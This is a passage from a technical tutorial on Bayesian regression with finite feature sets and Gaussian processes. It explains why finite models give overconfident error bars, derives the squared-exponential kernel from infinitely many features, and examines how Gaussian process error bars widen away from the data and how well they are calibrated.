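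The formula for f(2) in terms of the five observed function values has coefficients as large as 245, with alternating signs, so small errors in the observed values become large errors at x = 2. The variance bound there is about 690,000σ²/n, which guarantees a standard deviation of 0.1 only after about seven million observations. The weights of bumps centred much farther from the data are even harder to determine. A bump of width 1 centred ten units from an observation has a height of about 2 × 10⁻²² at that observation, so no realistic experiment would determine its weight.

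Some designs never reach full rank. Williams and colleagues analyze features shaped like the bars of a histogram, which do not overlap. If each bar has height 1 and each weight has unit prior variance, the function variance in a bar with m observations is

v(x) = 1/(1 + m/σ²).

A hundred observations in one bar, with noise variance 0.1, lower the variance of that bar's weight from 1 to 0.001. An empty bar keeps its prior variance of 1, because observations in other bars contain no information about its weight. This finite model therefore has the error bars we asked for at the start, at least inside the region the bars cover. For the same reason, it can't interpolate between neighbouring bars.

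Smooth bumps lie between these cases. Williams and colleagues tested 16 bumps and a constant on 1,000 inputs drawn from two clusters. In regions of high input density, the function variance was nearly inversely proportional to that density. They claim this relationship only for those regions, so it is not evidence about regions without data.

### Features that grow with distance

Straight lines and polynomials avoid the fading problem, because their features never vanish at large inputs. In the earlier example of a line with unit priors on intercept and slope, the standard deviation at x = 10 was 2.19 after one observation at each of −1 and 1. Now let n observations be split equally between the same two inputs, with noise variance 0.1 as before. ΦᵀΦ is n times the identity matrix, so the posterior precision matrix is (1 + 10n)I and

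v(x) = (1 + x²)/(1 + 10n).

| Observations | Standard deviation at x = 1 | Standard deviation at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.31 | 2.19 |
| 100 | 0.045 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.0045 | 0.03 |

In every row, the error bar at x = 10 is about seven times as wide as the one at x = 1. Going from two observations to 10,000 shrinks both by a factor of about 70, even though none of the new observations is near x = 10.

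The ratio of seven comes from the features, not the data. Suppose we add a third feature, x², also with unit prior variance, and keep the 10,000 observations at −1 and 1. The features 1 and x² both equal 1 there, so the observations determine the sum of their weights but don't constrain the difference, which keeps its prior variance of 2. At x = 10 these features are 1 and 100, and the function value includes 49.5 times the difference. The standard deviation there is about 70 instead of 0.03, solely because the function is now allowed to curve.

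Moving a third of the observations to x = 0 would make the three-feature design full-rank. The standard deviation at x = 10 would then be about 0.67, and it would fall in proportion to 1/√n as the number of observations n grew.

Global features do not always give error bars that grow away from the data. For example, the features sin x and cos x with unit prior variances have the kernel cos(x − x'), so the prior variance is 1 at every x. A single observation at x = 0 with noise variance 0.1 lowers the variance there to 1 − 1/1.1 ≈ 0.09. It does the same at every multiple of 2π, because every function in the model repeats with that period. A constant prior variance therefore does not guarantee wide error bars far from the data.

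Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela give another example with features log(1 + (x − c)²), centred on the training inputs. These features grow without limit, but in their illustration the error bars do not widen away from the data. At large x all the features approach 2 log|x|, so the function depends almost entirely on the sum of the weights, which the observations can determine well. The remaining uncertainty grows only logarithmically. Going from x = 10 to x = 100 only doubles 2 log|x|, from 4.6 to 9.2.

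### Can a finite model be more uncertain outside its data?

Ober fits three models to the same data, each with a different number of evenly spaced, bump-shaped features. The fits use the true noise variance and a prior variance tuned by maximizing the marginal likelihood. The error bars look reasonable near the observations, but Ober concludes that the models lack the capacity for higher uncertainty outside the data, and that infinitely many features would supply it.

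This holds for Ober's bumps when x is far enough from them that the prior variance has already vanished. It also eventually holds for any finite model with a full-rank design, because the variance then tends to zero at every x.

However, this claim is too strong for finite models in general. The straight-line model's standard deviation is seven times larger at x = 10 than at x = 1 for any number of observations. The five-bump model with data in its left half has a standard deviation of at most 0.07 at the observed inputs and 0.87 at x = 2, where it has features but no data. The histogram model can keep its full prior uncertainty in empty bars, however many observations fall in the other bars.

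It is more accurate to say that a finite model runs out of uncertainty as observations accumulate. The model can be more uncertain outside its data, but its uncertainty has only M independent directions, one per weight. There are more unexplored regions than weights, so the model cannot have independent uncertainty in each region. Whether this matters in practice depends on how strongly the observations constrain the features that are large where the user wants a prediction.

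### When the certainty is justified

The narrow error bars we have so far treated as a defect are correct if the function really is a weighted sum of the chosen features. Rasmussen and Williams show that when the assumed kernel and noise variance match the process that generated the data, the expected squared error at x equals v(x). If the true function is drawn from the five-bump prior, its value at x = 5 has a standard deviation of 0.011, and a wider error bar would overstate the uncertainty.

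This defence is more persuasive for the straight line. Suppose an engineer knows from physical theory that a spring's extension is proportional to the load within the range of interest. Thousands of measurements at small loads then determine the stiffness precisely, so the engineer can also predict the extension under a larger load. Ignoring those measurements because nobody has tested the larger load would waste good evidence. Rasmussen and Williams similarly say that if we knew linear regression was right for a problem, it would be natural to use it, even though it can't learn every function.

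This defence fails if the function is not a combination of the features, because the model is then misspecified and more data will not fix it. As Rasmussen and Williams explain, predictions from a finite set of features should converge to the best approximation those features allow, with regions that contain more inputs counting more. The distance between this approximation and the true function stays fixed while v(x) shrinks towards zero.

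A slight curve in the true function can make the model confident in a wrong prediction. Let the true function be x + 0.01x², and fit the straight-line model to observations at −1 and 1. The true values there are −0.99 and 1.01, which lie exactly on the line 0.01 + x. With many observations, the model therefore predicts about 10.01 at x = 10, where the true value is 11. This error is less than one posterior standard deviation after two observations, about three after 100, and about 31 after 10,000. The residuals don't reveal the error, because a line can match the true values at any two inputs exactly.

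Williams and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, but set aside, a third component of the error besides weight uncertainty and noise, which arises when the model is wrong. In some applications it is the largest component. *Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime* (Swinburne and Perez, 2024) studies fast models that imitate slow computer simulations. The simulations have almost no noise, training data are plentiful, and no choice of weights reproduces every output. Ordinary Bayesian regression then gives almost no uncertainty about the weights, although the predictions are still wrong.

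The simplest test fits a quadratic with three weights to 100 points on a sine wave. The errors are often larger than three Bayesian standard deviations, and the theory predicts that this mismatch will grow with more data. It occurs even within the range of the training points, where the model is not extrapolating.

Swinburne and Perez propose a measure of weight uncertainty that does not shrink to zero. For each training point, they find the weights that reproduce that point exactly and fit all the others as well as possible. If the features could represent the function, these fits would all agree. When they disagree, their spread measures how far the weights must move to fit individual points. Swinburne and Perez then take the smallest box in weight space that contains all the fits and treat all weights in it as equally likely.

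They applied it to a model of tungsten with 1,596 features that predicts energies and forces from the positions of atoms. Depending on the amount of training data, between 0.2% and 2% of 10,000 held-out values fell outside the range of predictions from the box. But the held-out values came from the same collection of atomic arrangements as the training data, so this result is more about wrong features than about predictions far from the data. *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) presents the same method and reports that it takes only about twice as long as standard Bayesian ridge regression.

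A more demanding test is whether the error bars remain useful for quantities the model was not trained to predict. Kermode (2026), in *Jackknife-conformal uncertainty for linear ACE potentials*, uses another linear model of atoms to predict 21 properties of silicon, including its elastic constants and the energies of defects and surfaces. Kermode estimates the uncertainty in the weights with the jackknife, which measures how much the fit changes when each atomic configuration is left out in turn. A single scale factor, set using errors in held-out forces, calibrates the intervals, which then cover most of the 21 properties.

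Kermode also rescales the Bayesian posterior by a calibrated factor, but the rescaled intervals cover fewer properties. The posterior has the wrong shape as well as the wrong size, since it assigns too little uncertainty to some combinations of weights relative to others. In practice, this limits how well widening all the error bars together can repair a finite model.

These experiments show that a good fit to the training data is not enough to justify a finite model. There must also be reason to believe that its features can represent the function wherever the predictions will be used. None of the experiments shows that an infinite model would have done better, since it can also be misspecified.

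### An assumption few users mean to make

In the Cambridge lecture *Finite and infinite basis GPs*, Ge (2025) argues that we should avoid finite models because they make much stronger assumptions about the data than infinite ones. Ge compares a model built from five local bumps with a Gaussian process built from bumps everywhere. Ge also quotes Oliver Cromwell's 1650 plea to "consider it possible that you are mistaken", which statisticians use as a warning against giving anything a prior probability of zero.

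The five-bump prior gives zero probability to the set of all functions that are not weighted sums of its five bumps. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so this set still has zero probability after any number of observations. Conflicting data will change the five weights but cannot add a sixth bump. The straight-line model rules out curvature in the same way, which is why 10,000 observations could not widen its error bar at x = 10.

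The engineer with the spring may accept this, because theory supports the straight line and suggests where it will fail. Someone who picks five bumps to fit a smooth curve to some measurements usually has no comparable reason to accept it. Choosing those bumps also commits them, before they measure anything, to 95% confidence that the function at x = 5 lies within about 0.02 of zero.

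## How does the squared-exponential kernel arise from infinitely many features?

Bumps along the whole line would keep the five-bump prior from fading at x = 5, but there would have to be infinitely many of them. With suitable weight variances, the sum that defines the kernel stays finite, as it did for the powers of x. For Gaussian bumps packed closely together, it becomes the squared-exponential kernel,

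k(x, x') = s² exp(−(x−x')²/(2L²)).

The constant s² is the prior variance, which is the same at every input because the kernel is stationary, meaning that it depends only on x − x'. L is the length-scale, the distance over which function values stay strongly correlated. Values one length-scale apart have correlation 0.61, and values three length-scales apart have correlation 0.01. Rasmussen and Williams describe this kernel as probably the most widely used in kernel methods.

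### A finer and finer grid of bumps

The features are Gaussian bumps of width ℓ, centred at every multiple of a spacing Δ along the whole line, and each bump's weight has an independent prior with mean 0 and variance σ_p²Δ. The constant σ_p² is the weight variance per unit length, because a stretch of length 1 holds 1/Δ bumps and their weight variances add up to σ_p² for any spacing.

The kernel sums, over all features, the weight variance times the feature's values at the two inputs. With c running over the centres, this is

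σ_p² Σ_c exp(−(x−c)²/(2ℓ²)) exp(−(x'−c)²/(2ℓ²)) Δ.

Apart from the constant σ_p², each term is the area of a strip of width Δ under a smooth curve in c. As Δ shrinks, the total area of the strips approaches the area under the curve, and the sum becomes an integral over the whole line:

k(x, x') = σ_p² ∫ exp(−[(x−c)² + (x'−c)²]/(2ℓ²)) dc.

Let m = (x + x')/2 be the midpoint of the two inputs. Completing the square in c gives

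(x−c)² + (x'−c)² = 2(c−m)² + (x−x')²/2.

The last term does not contain c, so it comes out of the integral as the factor exp(−(x−x')²/(4ℓ²)). The remaining integral, of exp(−(c−m)²/ℓ²), equals √π ℓ for every m, because moving the midpoint shifts the curve along the line without changing its area. The result is

k(x, x') = √π ℓ σ_p² exp(−(x−x')²/(4ℓ²)).

This is the squared-exponential kernel with prior variance s² = √π ℓ σ_p². At every spacing the function values are jointly Gaussian, and their covariances converge, so the limit is a Gaussian process. Rasmussen and Williams adapted the derivation from David MacKay. Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela also follow MacKay, and interpret the result as a relevance vector machine with an extra bump at every point of the input space. Ge stresses that the bumps are not only at the training inputs.

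Other feature shapes also give stationary kernels. For example, placing histogram bars of height 1 and width b at every position gives the covariance σ_p² max(b − |x−x'|, 0), where the max term is the length of the range of positions at which a bar covers both inputs. The earlier histogram model could not interpolate between neighbouring bars, but this one can, because its bars overlap and nearby inputs share most of their weights.

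### Why the length-scale is √2 times the bump width

Matching 4ℓ² with 2L² gives L = √2 ℓ, so the function values stay correlated over a longer distance than the width of one bump. If two inputs are 2ℓ apart, a bump centred on one has a height of exp(−2) ≈ 0.14 at the other. But a bump centred halfway between them has a height of 0.61 at both, and many intermediate bumps contribute to the covariance, so the correlation between the two function values is higher, exp(−1) ≈ 0.37.

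To get a length-scale L of 1, the bumps must have a width ℓ of about 0.71. Distinguishing the two widths also helps in reading the prediction formula, where the posterior mean is a weighted sum of n kernel functions, one centred on each observation. These functions are easy to confuse with the features, but they have width L, while the features have width ℓ and also lie where there are no observations.

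### Why the weight variance must shrink

The number of bumps that contribute noticeably at a given input is proportional to ℓ/Δ. If every weight kept a variance of 1 as the spacing shrank, the prior variance of the function would be about √π ℓ/Δ. With ℓ = 1, that is 1.77 at a spacing of 1, 17.7 at a spacing of 0.1 and 177 at a spacing of 0.01. The correlations would hardly change, but the variance would grow without bound, so the limiting model would have no usable prior. Even with finitely many bumps, a large prior variance makes the model fit more of the measurement noise.

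If the weight variance instead shrinks too fast, the prior variance tends to zero. With weight variance Δ², for example, the prior variance is about √π ℓΔ, and the limiting prior puts all its probability on the function that is zero everywhere. Only a weight variance proportional to Δ offsets the growing number of bumps. Each weight then has a standard deviation of σ_p√Δ, so on a fine grid no single bump influences the function much.

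Published derivations do not all scale the weights in this way. Rasmussen and Williams put N bumps on an interval and give each weight the variance σ_p²/N. This has a sensible limit on a fixed interval, but σ_p² has to grow as the interval expands to cover the line. Ge's slides use weights with standard deviation 1/N at spacing 1/√N, which taken literally makes the prior variance fall as N^(−3/2). Dive into Deep Learning spreads J bumps between −log J and log J, with weight variance σ²/J. For σ² = ℓ = 1, this gives a prior variance of about 0.13 with a thousand bumps and 0.06 with a million, and the variance tends to zero as J grows. All these derivations give the correct correlations. The scaling affects only the constant in front of the kernel, which users usually tune to the data.

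### Comparison with the five bumps

The running example has bumps of width 1, spacing 1 and unit weight variances, so it corresponds to σ_p² = 1. It is the unit-spaced grid with all but five of the bumps removed. In the infinite limit, the prior variance is √π ≈ 1.772 at every input. The five-bump model has the same variance at x = 0 to three decimal places, since the missing bumps contribute almost nothing there. The correlation between f(0) and f(1) is also about the same in both models, exp(−1/4) ≈ 0.78. But at x = 5, the standard deviation is 1.33 in the infinite model and 0.011 in the five-bump model.

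Unlike the five-bump model, the infinite model has centres that cover the whole line and are dense. We can separate these two differences by covering the line at different spacings. In the table, ℓ = σ_p² = 1, so the weight variance equals the spacing.

| Spacing | Lowest prior variance | Highest prior variance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.15 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 1.47 | 2.07 |
| 1 | 1.7723 | 1.7726 |
| 0.5 | 1.7725 | 1.7725 |

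All four grids cover the whole line with infinitely many bumps, so the prior variance does not fade at large x in any of them. At a spacing of 4, gaps between the bumps make the variance high at the centres and low halfway between them. At a spacing of 1, the variance is already within about one part in 10,000 of √π. The relative size of the ripple is roughly 2 exp(−π²ℓ²/Δ²), which shrinks extremely fast once the spacing is smaller than the width and vanishes in the dense limit. The covariances have the same relative ripple, so a unit-spaced grid has nearly the same kernel as the dense limit. The remaining differences could still matter with very precise observations, which can reduce the posterior variance below them.

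### Infinitely many bumps in a limited region

The covariance still fades away from the centres if infinitely many of them fill only a bounded interval. If they are dense only between −2.5 and 2.5, the interval the five bumps cover when each represents one unit of length, the derivation is the same until the last integral, which now runs only over this interval. Its value depends on the midpoint m, so the kernel is no longer stationary. For two inputs far outside the interval, almost none of the area under exp(−(c−m)²/ℓ²) lies within it, so the covariance is close to zero.

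This model has infinitely many features and its kernel is not degenerate, so its rank is no longer limited and no finite number of function values determines the rest exactly. But its prior standard deviation still fades. At x = 5 it is 0.019, compared with 0.011 for five bumps.

Spreading the centres more gradually only delays the fading. In *Computing with infinite networks*, Williams draws the centres from a Gaussian distribution. Radford Neal had shown in 1994 that a Bayesian neural network with one hidden layer becomes a Gaussian process as the number of hidden units goes to infinity, but his argument did not give the kernel. Williams derived kernels for two kinds of hidden unit, one of which is a Gaussian bump, and remarked that, paradoxically, an infinite network may be easier to compute with than a finite one.

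Let the centres have mean 0 and standard deviation τ, and let the variances of all H weights add up to a fixed total T, so that each has variance T/H. As H goes to infinity, the kernel becomes

k(x, x') = T (ℓ/σ_m) exp(−x²/(2σ_m²)) exp(−x'²/(2σ_m²)) exp(−(x−x')²/(2σ_s²)),

with σ_m² = 2τ² + ℓ² and σ_s² = 2ℓ² + ℓ⁴/τ². The factor containing x − x' is a squared-exponential kernel. The two factors before it make the prior variance decay with distance from the origin, in proportion to exp(−x²/σ_m²), while the correlation between two function values still depends only on their separation.

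The next table gives prior standard deviations for bumps of width 1. In the middle column τ is 2, and T is chosen to make the variance at the origin equal to √π.

| x | Centres dense from −2.5 to 2.5 | Gaussian-distributed centres | Centres dense on the whole line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 0.019 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.005 | 1.33 |

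Williams points out that the decay hardly affects predictions if σ_m is much larger than the region containing the data. Error bars far outside that region would still be too narrow.

As τ goes to infinity, σ_m also goes to infinity and σ_s² tends to 2ℓ², so the kernel again becomes squared-exponential, with the same factor of √2. T has to grow in proportion to τ to keep the prior variance from vanishing. Williams warns in a footnote that if T goes to infinity, the central limit theorem no longer applies and the process would not be Gaussian. This is true when the randomly placed centres spread out faster than new ones are added, because each input then has only a few bumps nearby. The problem does not arise if H goes to infinity first, or on the regular grid, where the centres are fixed and the weights are Gaussian.

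### The same kernel from powers of x

The squared-exponential kernel also has a feature list that contains no grid. Expanding the square (x−x')² splits the kernel into three factors:

s² exp(−x²/(2L²)) exp(−x'²/(2L²)) exp(xx'/L²).

With L = 1, the third factor is exp(xx'), the kernel obtained earlier from powers of x with weight variances 1/p!. Its Taylor series is the sum of (xx')^p/(L^(2p) p!) over p = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Sharing each term equally between x and x' gives the features

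φ_p(x) = x^p exp(−x²/(2L²))/(L^p √p!),

each with weight variance s². Cotter, Keshet and Srebro (2011), in *Explicit Approximations of the Gaussian Kernel*, use the first few of these features to speed up the training of classifiers. They note that the features, unlike the kernel, depend on where the origin is. Measuring x from a different point produces a different feature list for the same kernel.

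The prior variance at x is s² times the sum of the squared features, which is

exp(−x²/L²) Σ_p (x²/L²)^p/p! = 1.

The terms of this sum are the probabilities of a Poisson distribution with mean (x/L)², and each is the fraction of the prior variance at x that comes from one feature. At x = 0 all of the variance comes from p = 0. At x = 5L the mean is 25, and nearly all of the variance comes from degrees between about 15 and 35. Keeping only the first five features preserves 99.6% of the prior variance at x = L and 63% at 2L, but less than a millionth at 5L.

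The Gaussian factor eventually outweighs the growth of x^p, so each feature peaks at x = L√p, with a mirror-image peak at −L√p that has the opposite sign when p is odd. Bisiacco and Pillonetto (2024), in *Gaussian kernel expansion with basis functions uniformly bounded in L∞*, show that for large p each peak is approximately a Gaussian bump. In the present notation its width is L/√2, which equals the width ℓ of the bumps on the grid. As p increases, the peaks get lower but closer together, and these two effects cancel, keeping the variance constant.

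Bisiacco and Pillonetto also prove that if a stationary kernel's covariance falls to zero at large distances, its individual features must fade too. However the kernel is written as a countable sum over features, every feature with a positive weight variance tends to zero far away.

Suppose, for contradiction, that one feature does not fade. Then we can choose n inputs, as far apart as we like, where the feature's absolute value exceeds some fixed δ > 0. We multiply the function value at each input by the sign of the feature there, add the results, and divide by √n. Since the inputs are far apart, the function values are almost uncorrelated, so the variance of this combination is close to the variance of a single value. But the chosen feature alone contributes at least nδ² times its weight variance, which grows without bound as n increases.

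Therefore, no finite part of such a list can maintain the prior variance far from the data, whichever features we choose. The full list can, because different features supply the variance at different distances. Bisiacco and Pillonetto show that if all the features stay below some common height, this requires their weight variances to have an infinite sum. The grid on the whole line meets this requirement because it has a variance of σ_p² for every unit of length. The models with bounded or Gaussian-distributed centres have a finite total, and their prior variance fades.

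### The same kernel from waves

Sines and cosines do not fade, yet they too can produce the squared-exponential kernel. The University of Toronto's *Gaussian Process Models*, a set of lecture slides, derives it this way. Draw H frequencies ω₁, …, ω_H from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/L. For each frequency use the two features sin(ωx) and cos(ωx), with independent weights of variance s²/H. Since

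sin(ωx) sin(ωx') + cos(ωx) cos(ωx') = cos(ω(x−x')),

the kernel is s² times the average of cos(ω_h(x−x')) over the H frequencies. As H goes to infinity, the average becomes an integral over the Gaussian distribution, whose value is exp(−(x−x')²/(2L²)).

A single frequency already gives a constant prior variance, but its functions repeat, as in the earlier example with sin x and cos x. With a continuous range of frequencies, the cosines agree at short distances but go out of phase at long ones and cancel. At a distance of 5L their average is exp(−12.5), or about four in a million, so the function values are practically independent. With 100 randomly drawn frequencies, as in the random Fourier features approximation, the average at long distances is typically about 0.07 and does not converge to zero.

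The theorem about fading features covers only features that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The limit uses a continuous range of frequencies, none of which has a positive share of the variance, so it does not contradict the theorem.

Other stationary kernels correspond to other distributions of frequencies. Bochner's theorem states that a continuous function of x − x' is a valid kernel if and only if it is a combination of such waves with nonnegative amounts of variance and a finite total. When the variance is spread smoothly over the frequencies, the amount per unit of frequency is the spectral density S(ω), and

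k(x, x') = ∫ S(ω) cos(ω(x−x')) dω.

Setting x = x' shows that the total area under S is the prior variance. Rasmussen and Williams compare requiring S to be nonnegative with requiring the prior covariance matrix of the weights to be positive semidefinite. Violating either requirement would imply a negative variance.

The theorem rules out some plausible-looking kernels. Suppose the correlation falls continuously with distance d, as 1 − d² up to d = 1, and is zero beyond. To find the spectral density, we multiply this function by cos(ωd), integrate over positive and negative distances and divide by 2π, which gives 4(sin ω − ω cos ω)/(2πω³). This is negative at ω = 2π, so no set of features has this kernel.

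For the squared-exponential kernel the spectral density is itself Gaussian:

S(ω) = s² (L/√(2π)) exp(−L²ω²/2).

About 95% of the prior variance lies at frequencies below 1.96/L, which correspond to wavelengths longer than about 3.2L. The variance falls so quickly at higher frequencies that functions drawn from the prior are extremely smooth. *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel* (Karvonen and Oates, 2026) argues that this rapid decay leads to overconfident error bars.

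The spectral density also gives the factor of √2. The Fourier transform of a bump of width ℓ is proportional to exp(−ℓ²ω²/2). Weights on a dense grid have the same variance at every frequency, and the bump multiplies the amplitude of each wave by the bump's transform at that frequency. Variance is proportional to amplitude squared, so the spectral density is proportional to exp(−ℓ²ω²), which matches exp(−L²ω²/2) when L = √2 ℓ.

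### Several inputs

With D input variables, x and c are vectors, and a bump is exp(−|x−c|²/(2ℓ²)). This is a product of D one-dimensional bumps. On a grid with spacing Δ in every direction, each bump occupies a cell of volume Δ^D, so its weight variance must be σ_p²Δ^D. The integral over centres is then a product of D one-dimensional integrals, and the kernel is

k(x, x') = (√π ℓ)^D σ_p² exp(−|x−x'|²/(4ℓ²)).

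The length-scale is still √2 times the bump width. If each variable has its own bump width, it also has its own length-scale, so the function can vary quickly with one variable and slowly with another.

The other two feature lists also extend to D input variables. The frequencies become vectors whose D components are independent Gaussian variables with standard deviation 1/L. The powers of x become products of powers of the separate variables, and Cotter and colleagues count (D+r)!/(D! r!) of them up to total degree r. For ten variables and degree 25, that is about 184 million features, which would still provide only 55% of the prior variance at a distance of 5L from the origin.

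The kernel includes all the features with very little computation. With ten variables, evaluating it for a pair of inputs takes ten subtractions, ten squares and one exponential. However, it does not reduce the amount of data needed to learn the function. In ten dimensions, the function values at two inputs that differ by one length-scale in every variable have a correlation of exp(−5), or about 0.007, so observing one value gives almost no information about the other.

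## Why do a Gaussian process's error bars widen away from the data, and can they be trusted?

The kernel √π exp(−(x−x')²/4), the dense limit of width-1 bumps along the whole line, gives every function value a prior standard deviation of 1.33. Observations lower it nearby, and the variance formula

v(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(x)

determines how far the effect reaches. The second term depends on x only through k(x), the covariances between f(x) and the function values at the observed inputs. These covariances fall towards zero as x moves away from the data, so v(x) returns to the prior variance k(x, x). The posterior mean, k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y, contains the same vector and returns to the prior mean, which is zero here.

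### The return to the prior after one observation

With a single observation at x = 0 and noise variance 0.1, the formula becomes

v(x) = 1.772 − 1.678 exp(−x²/2).

The table also shows the posterior mean if the observed output is 2.

| x | Prior correlation with f(0) | Posterior mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.89 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 1.47 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 1.24 |
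| 3 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 1.33 |

The length-scale L is √2 ≈ 1.41. At two length-scales from the observation, the standard deviation is 99% of its prior value. The mean returns to its prior value more slowly because it is proportional to the correlation, while the reduction in variance is proportional to the correlation squared.

Adding observations only slightly extends the distance over which the data narrow the error bars. Every eigenvalue of K + σ²I is at least σ², so the reduction in variance is at most |k(x)|²/σ². For 1,000 observations that are all at least seven units from x, this bound is less than one part in a million. At five units it is 0.12, which leaves a standard deviation of at least 1.29. Closer to the data the bound is too loose to be useful, and many precise observations can narrow the error bars some distance beyond the last one.

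The error bars widen only if, far from the data, the prior variance persists and the covariances with the data points vanish. The prior variance does not persist in the five-bump model, and the covariances do not vanish in the model with features sin x and cos x.

Gramacy's textbook chapter *Gaussian Process Regression* compares the error bars to a string of sausages, narrow at the observations and wide between them. The chapter also notes that neither Gaussian processes nor polynomial regression extrapolates reliably outside the data, but a polynomial can diverge in any direction, whereas a Gaussian process always levels off at the same mean and variance.

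### The far error bar is an assumption

Far from the data, the model's 95% interval is 0 ± 2.61 whatever the observations were. If the function's values there vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1.33, the interval contains 95% of them. If they vary by the same amount around 3, the interval is just as wide but contains only 38% of them.

The review *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) illustrates this with a one-dimensional example. A Gaussian process, two kinds of neural network with built-in uncertainty, and a third network with intervals calibrated on held-out data are all fitted to observations of the same function in a limited interval. Their predictions and error bars are similar inside that interval, but outside it they depend on each method's assumptions, which for the Gaussian process means the kernel. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) reports a similar result for six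 classification methods, including a Gaussian process. In the tails of the test data, each method was poorly calibrated unless the true class probabilities happened to match its extrapolation.

### Choosing the settings by marginal likelihood

Few users know the prior variance s², the length-scale L and the noise variance σ² in advance. They usually choose the values that maximize the marginal likelihood, the density of the observed outputs under the prior. The outputs have covariance K + σ²I, so the logarithm of this density is

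log p(y) = −½yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log|K + σ²I| − (n/2) log 2π.

The first term rewards a good fit, and the second penalizes a prior that allows too wide a range of outputs.

*Regression* shows how the settings trade off against each other, using data from a squared-exponential process with L = 1, s = 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. With L fixed at 0.3, the best-fitting noise standard deviation drops to 0.00005, and the function bends sharply to pass through every point. With L fixed at 3, it rises to 0.89, and the function varies slowly while the data look very noisy around it. The marginal likelihood is clearly higher for the true settings than for either alternative. The fitted prior standard deviations are 1.08 and 1.16, so all three models have similar error bars far from the data, but they differ in how quickly the error bars reach that width.

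The same density is also the product of the predictive densities of each output given the ones before it. If we take the observations from left to right, only the first factor evaluates a prediction made from the prior alone. The others evaluate predictions that use observations to the left, often close neighbours. The marginal likelihood is therefore higher for settings that predict well over the distances between observations, and it contains little direct evidence about predictions far outside the data.

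A single observation gives only weak evidence about the prior standard deviation s. Under the prior, the output y has variance s² + σ², where σ² is the noise variance, so the marginal likelihood is highest at s² = y² − σ². With σ² = 0.1, an output of 2 gives s = 1.97, and an output of 0.5 gives s = 0.39. The length-scale does not appear in this density, so the observation cannot determine it. Many observations within a small fraction of a length-scale are not much better if the noise is appreciable, because the function values at those inputs are nearly equal.

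### What wrong settings do outside the data

Suppose the true function comes from the prior with standard deviation 1.33, but the single output lies between −0.5 and 0.5, which has a probability of 29%. The estimated prior standard deviation is then at most 0.39. Far from the data, the 95% intervals extend at most 0.76 either side of zero and contain the true value at most 43% of the time, and this error does not shrink with distance.

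A length-scale that is too long has a more local effect. Let the true kernel be √π exp(−(x−x')²/4) as before, and let the model use a length-scale three times as long, with kernel √π exp(−(x−x')²/36). After one observation at x = 0, the model predicts f(x) as ay, with a = 0.947 exp(−x²/36). Its actual mean squared error, averaged over functions from the true prior, is

√π − 2a√π exp(−x²/4) + a²(√π + 0.1).

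| x | Stated standard deviation | Actual root-mean-square error | Error with the true kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 1.59 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.48 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

At x = 3 the model's 95% intervals contain the true value about 72% of the time. Its predictions are also worse than ignoring the observation and predicting zero, which would give an error of 1.33. By x = 10 the model has returned to its prior, which is correct here, so the problem is gone. A length-scale that is too short instead makes the error bars near the data wider than necessary.

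### Trends and changes in roughness

A Gaussian process with mean zero and a stationary kernel fits a rising trend within the data, but its predictions return to zero outside. Suppose the true function is 0.5x and the observations lie between −1 and 1. At x = 10 the true value is 5, but the model predicts approximately zero with a standard deviation of 1.33. The error is 3.8 standard deviations and grows with distance.

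*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) reports this effect in simulated buildings, whose heating load rises with the area of glazing. They trained models on buildings with glazing ratios up to 25% and tested them at 40%, where the average load was 25.4 kWh/m². The Gaussian process predicted 21.9, less than the roughly 22.8 at 25% glazing, because its mean had begun to return to the prior mean. An ensemble of neural networks continued the upward trend and predicted 24.5.

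A modeller who expects a trend can add the straight-line kernel 1 + xx' to the squared-exponential kernel, which adds a random line to the random curve. The prior variance is then 1.77 + 1 + x², and the mean follows the fitted line outside the data. This replaces the assumption that the function returns to zero with the assumption that the trend continues, and it may be impossible to tell from the observations which is right.

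A stationary kernel also assumes that the function is equally variable everywhere. Gramacy introduces a test function that violates this assumption, x₁ exp(−x₁² − x₂²). It has a peak of 0.43 and a trough of −0.43 near the origin, but is within 0.001 of zero more than three units away. A prior standard deviation that matched observations from the flat part would be hundreds of times too small near the origin.

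The relationship between inputs and output can also change while the inputs stay close to the training data, and distance from the data does not reveal the resulting errors. Lawal and colleagues trained models on data from before December 2004 to convert the readings of a cheap air-quality sensor in an Italian city into carbon monoxide concentrations. They then tested the models on the following winter. For any single input, at most 1.6% of the winter readings fell outside the training range, so little in the inputs would have widened the Gaussian process's error bars. From December to March, its 95% intervals contained only 69% to 74% of each month's measurements.

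### Calibration with estimated settings

Even between the observations, tuned error bars are often miscalibrated. In *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*, Pion and Vazquez (2025) fitted Matérn kernels by maximum likelihood to noise-free values of standard test functions, with 20 observations per input variable. They then tested the 95% intervals at 4,000 inputs drawn uniformly from the same domain. Averaged over 100 repetitions, the intervals contained between 88% and 100% of the test values, depending on the function. The fitted settings gave accurate predictions, but maximum likelihood did not ensure that the predicted variances matched the errors.

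*Comparing Scale Parameter Estimators for Gaussian Process Interpolation* (Naslidnyk, Kanagawa and colleagues, 2023) analyzes the simplest case, where the observations are exact and the kernel is fixed except for an overall factor s². This factor multiplies every posterior variance but does not affect the predicted mean. The paper calls the error bars asymptotically calibrated if they shrink at the same rate as the actual errors as observations fill an interval.

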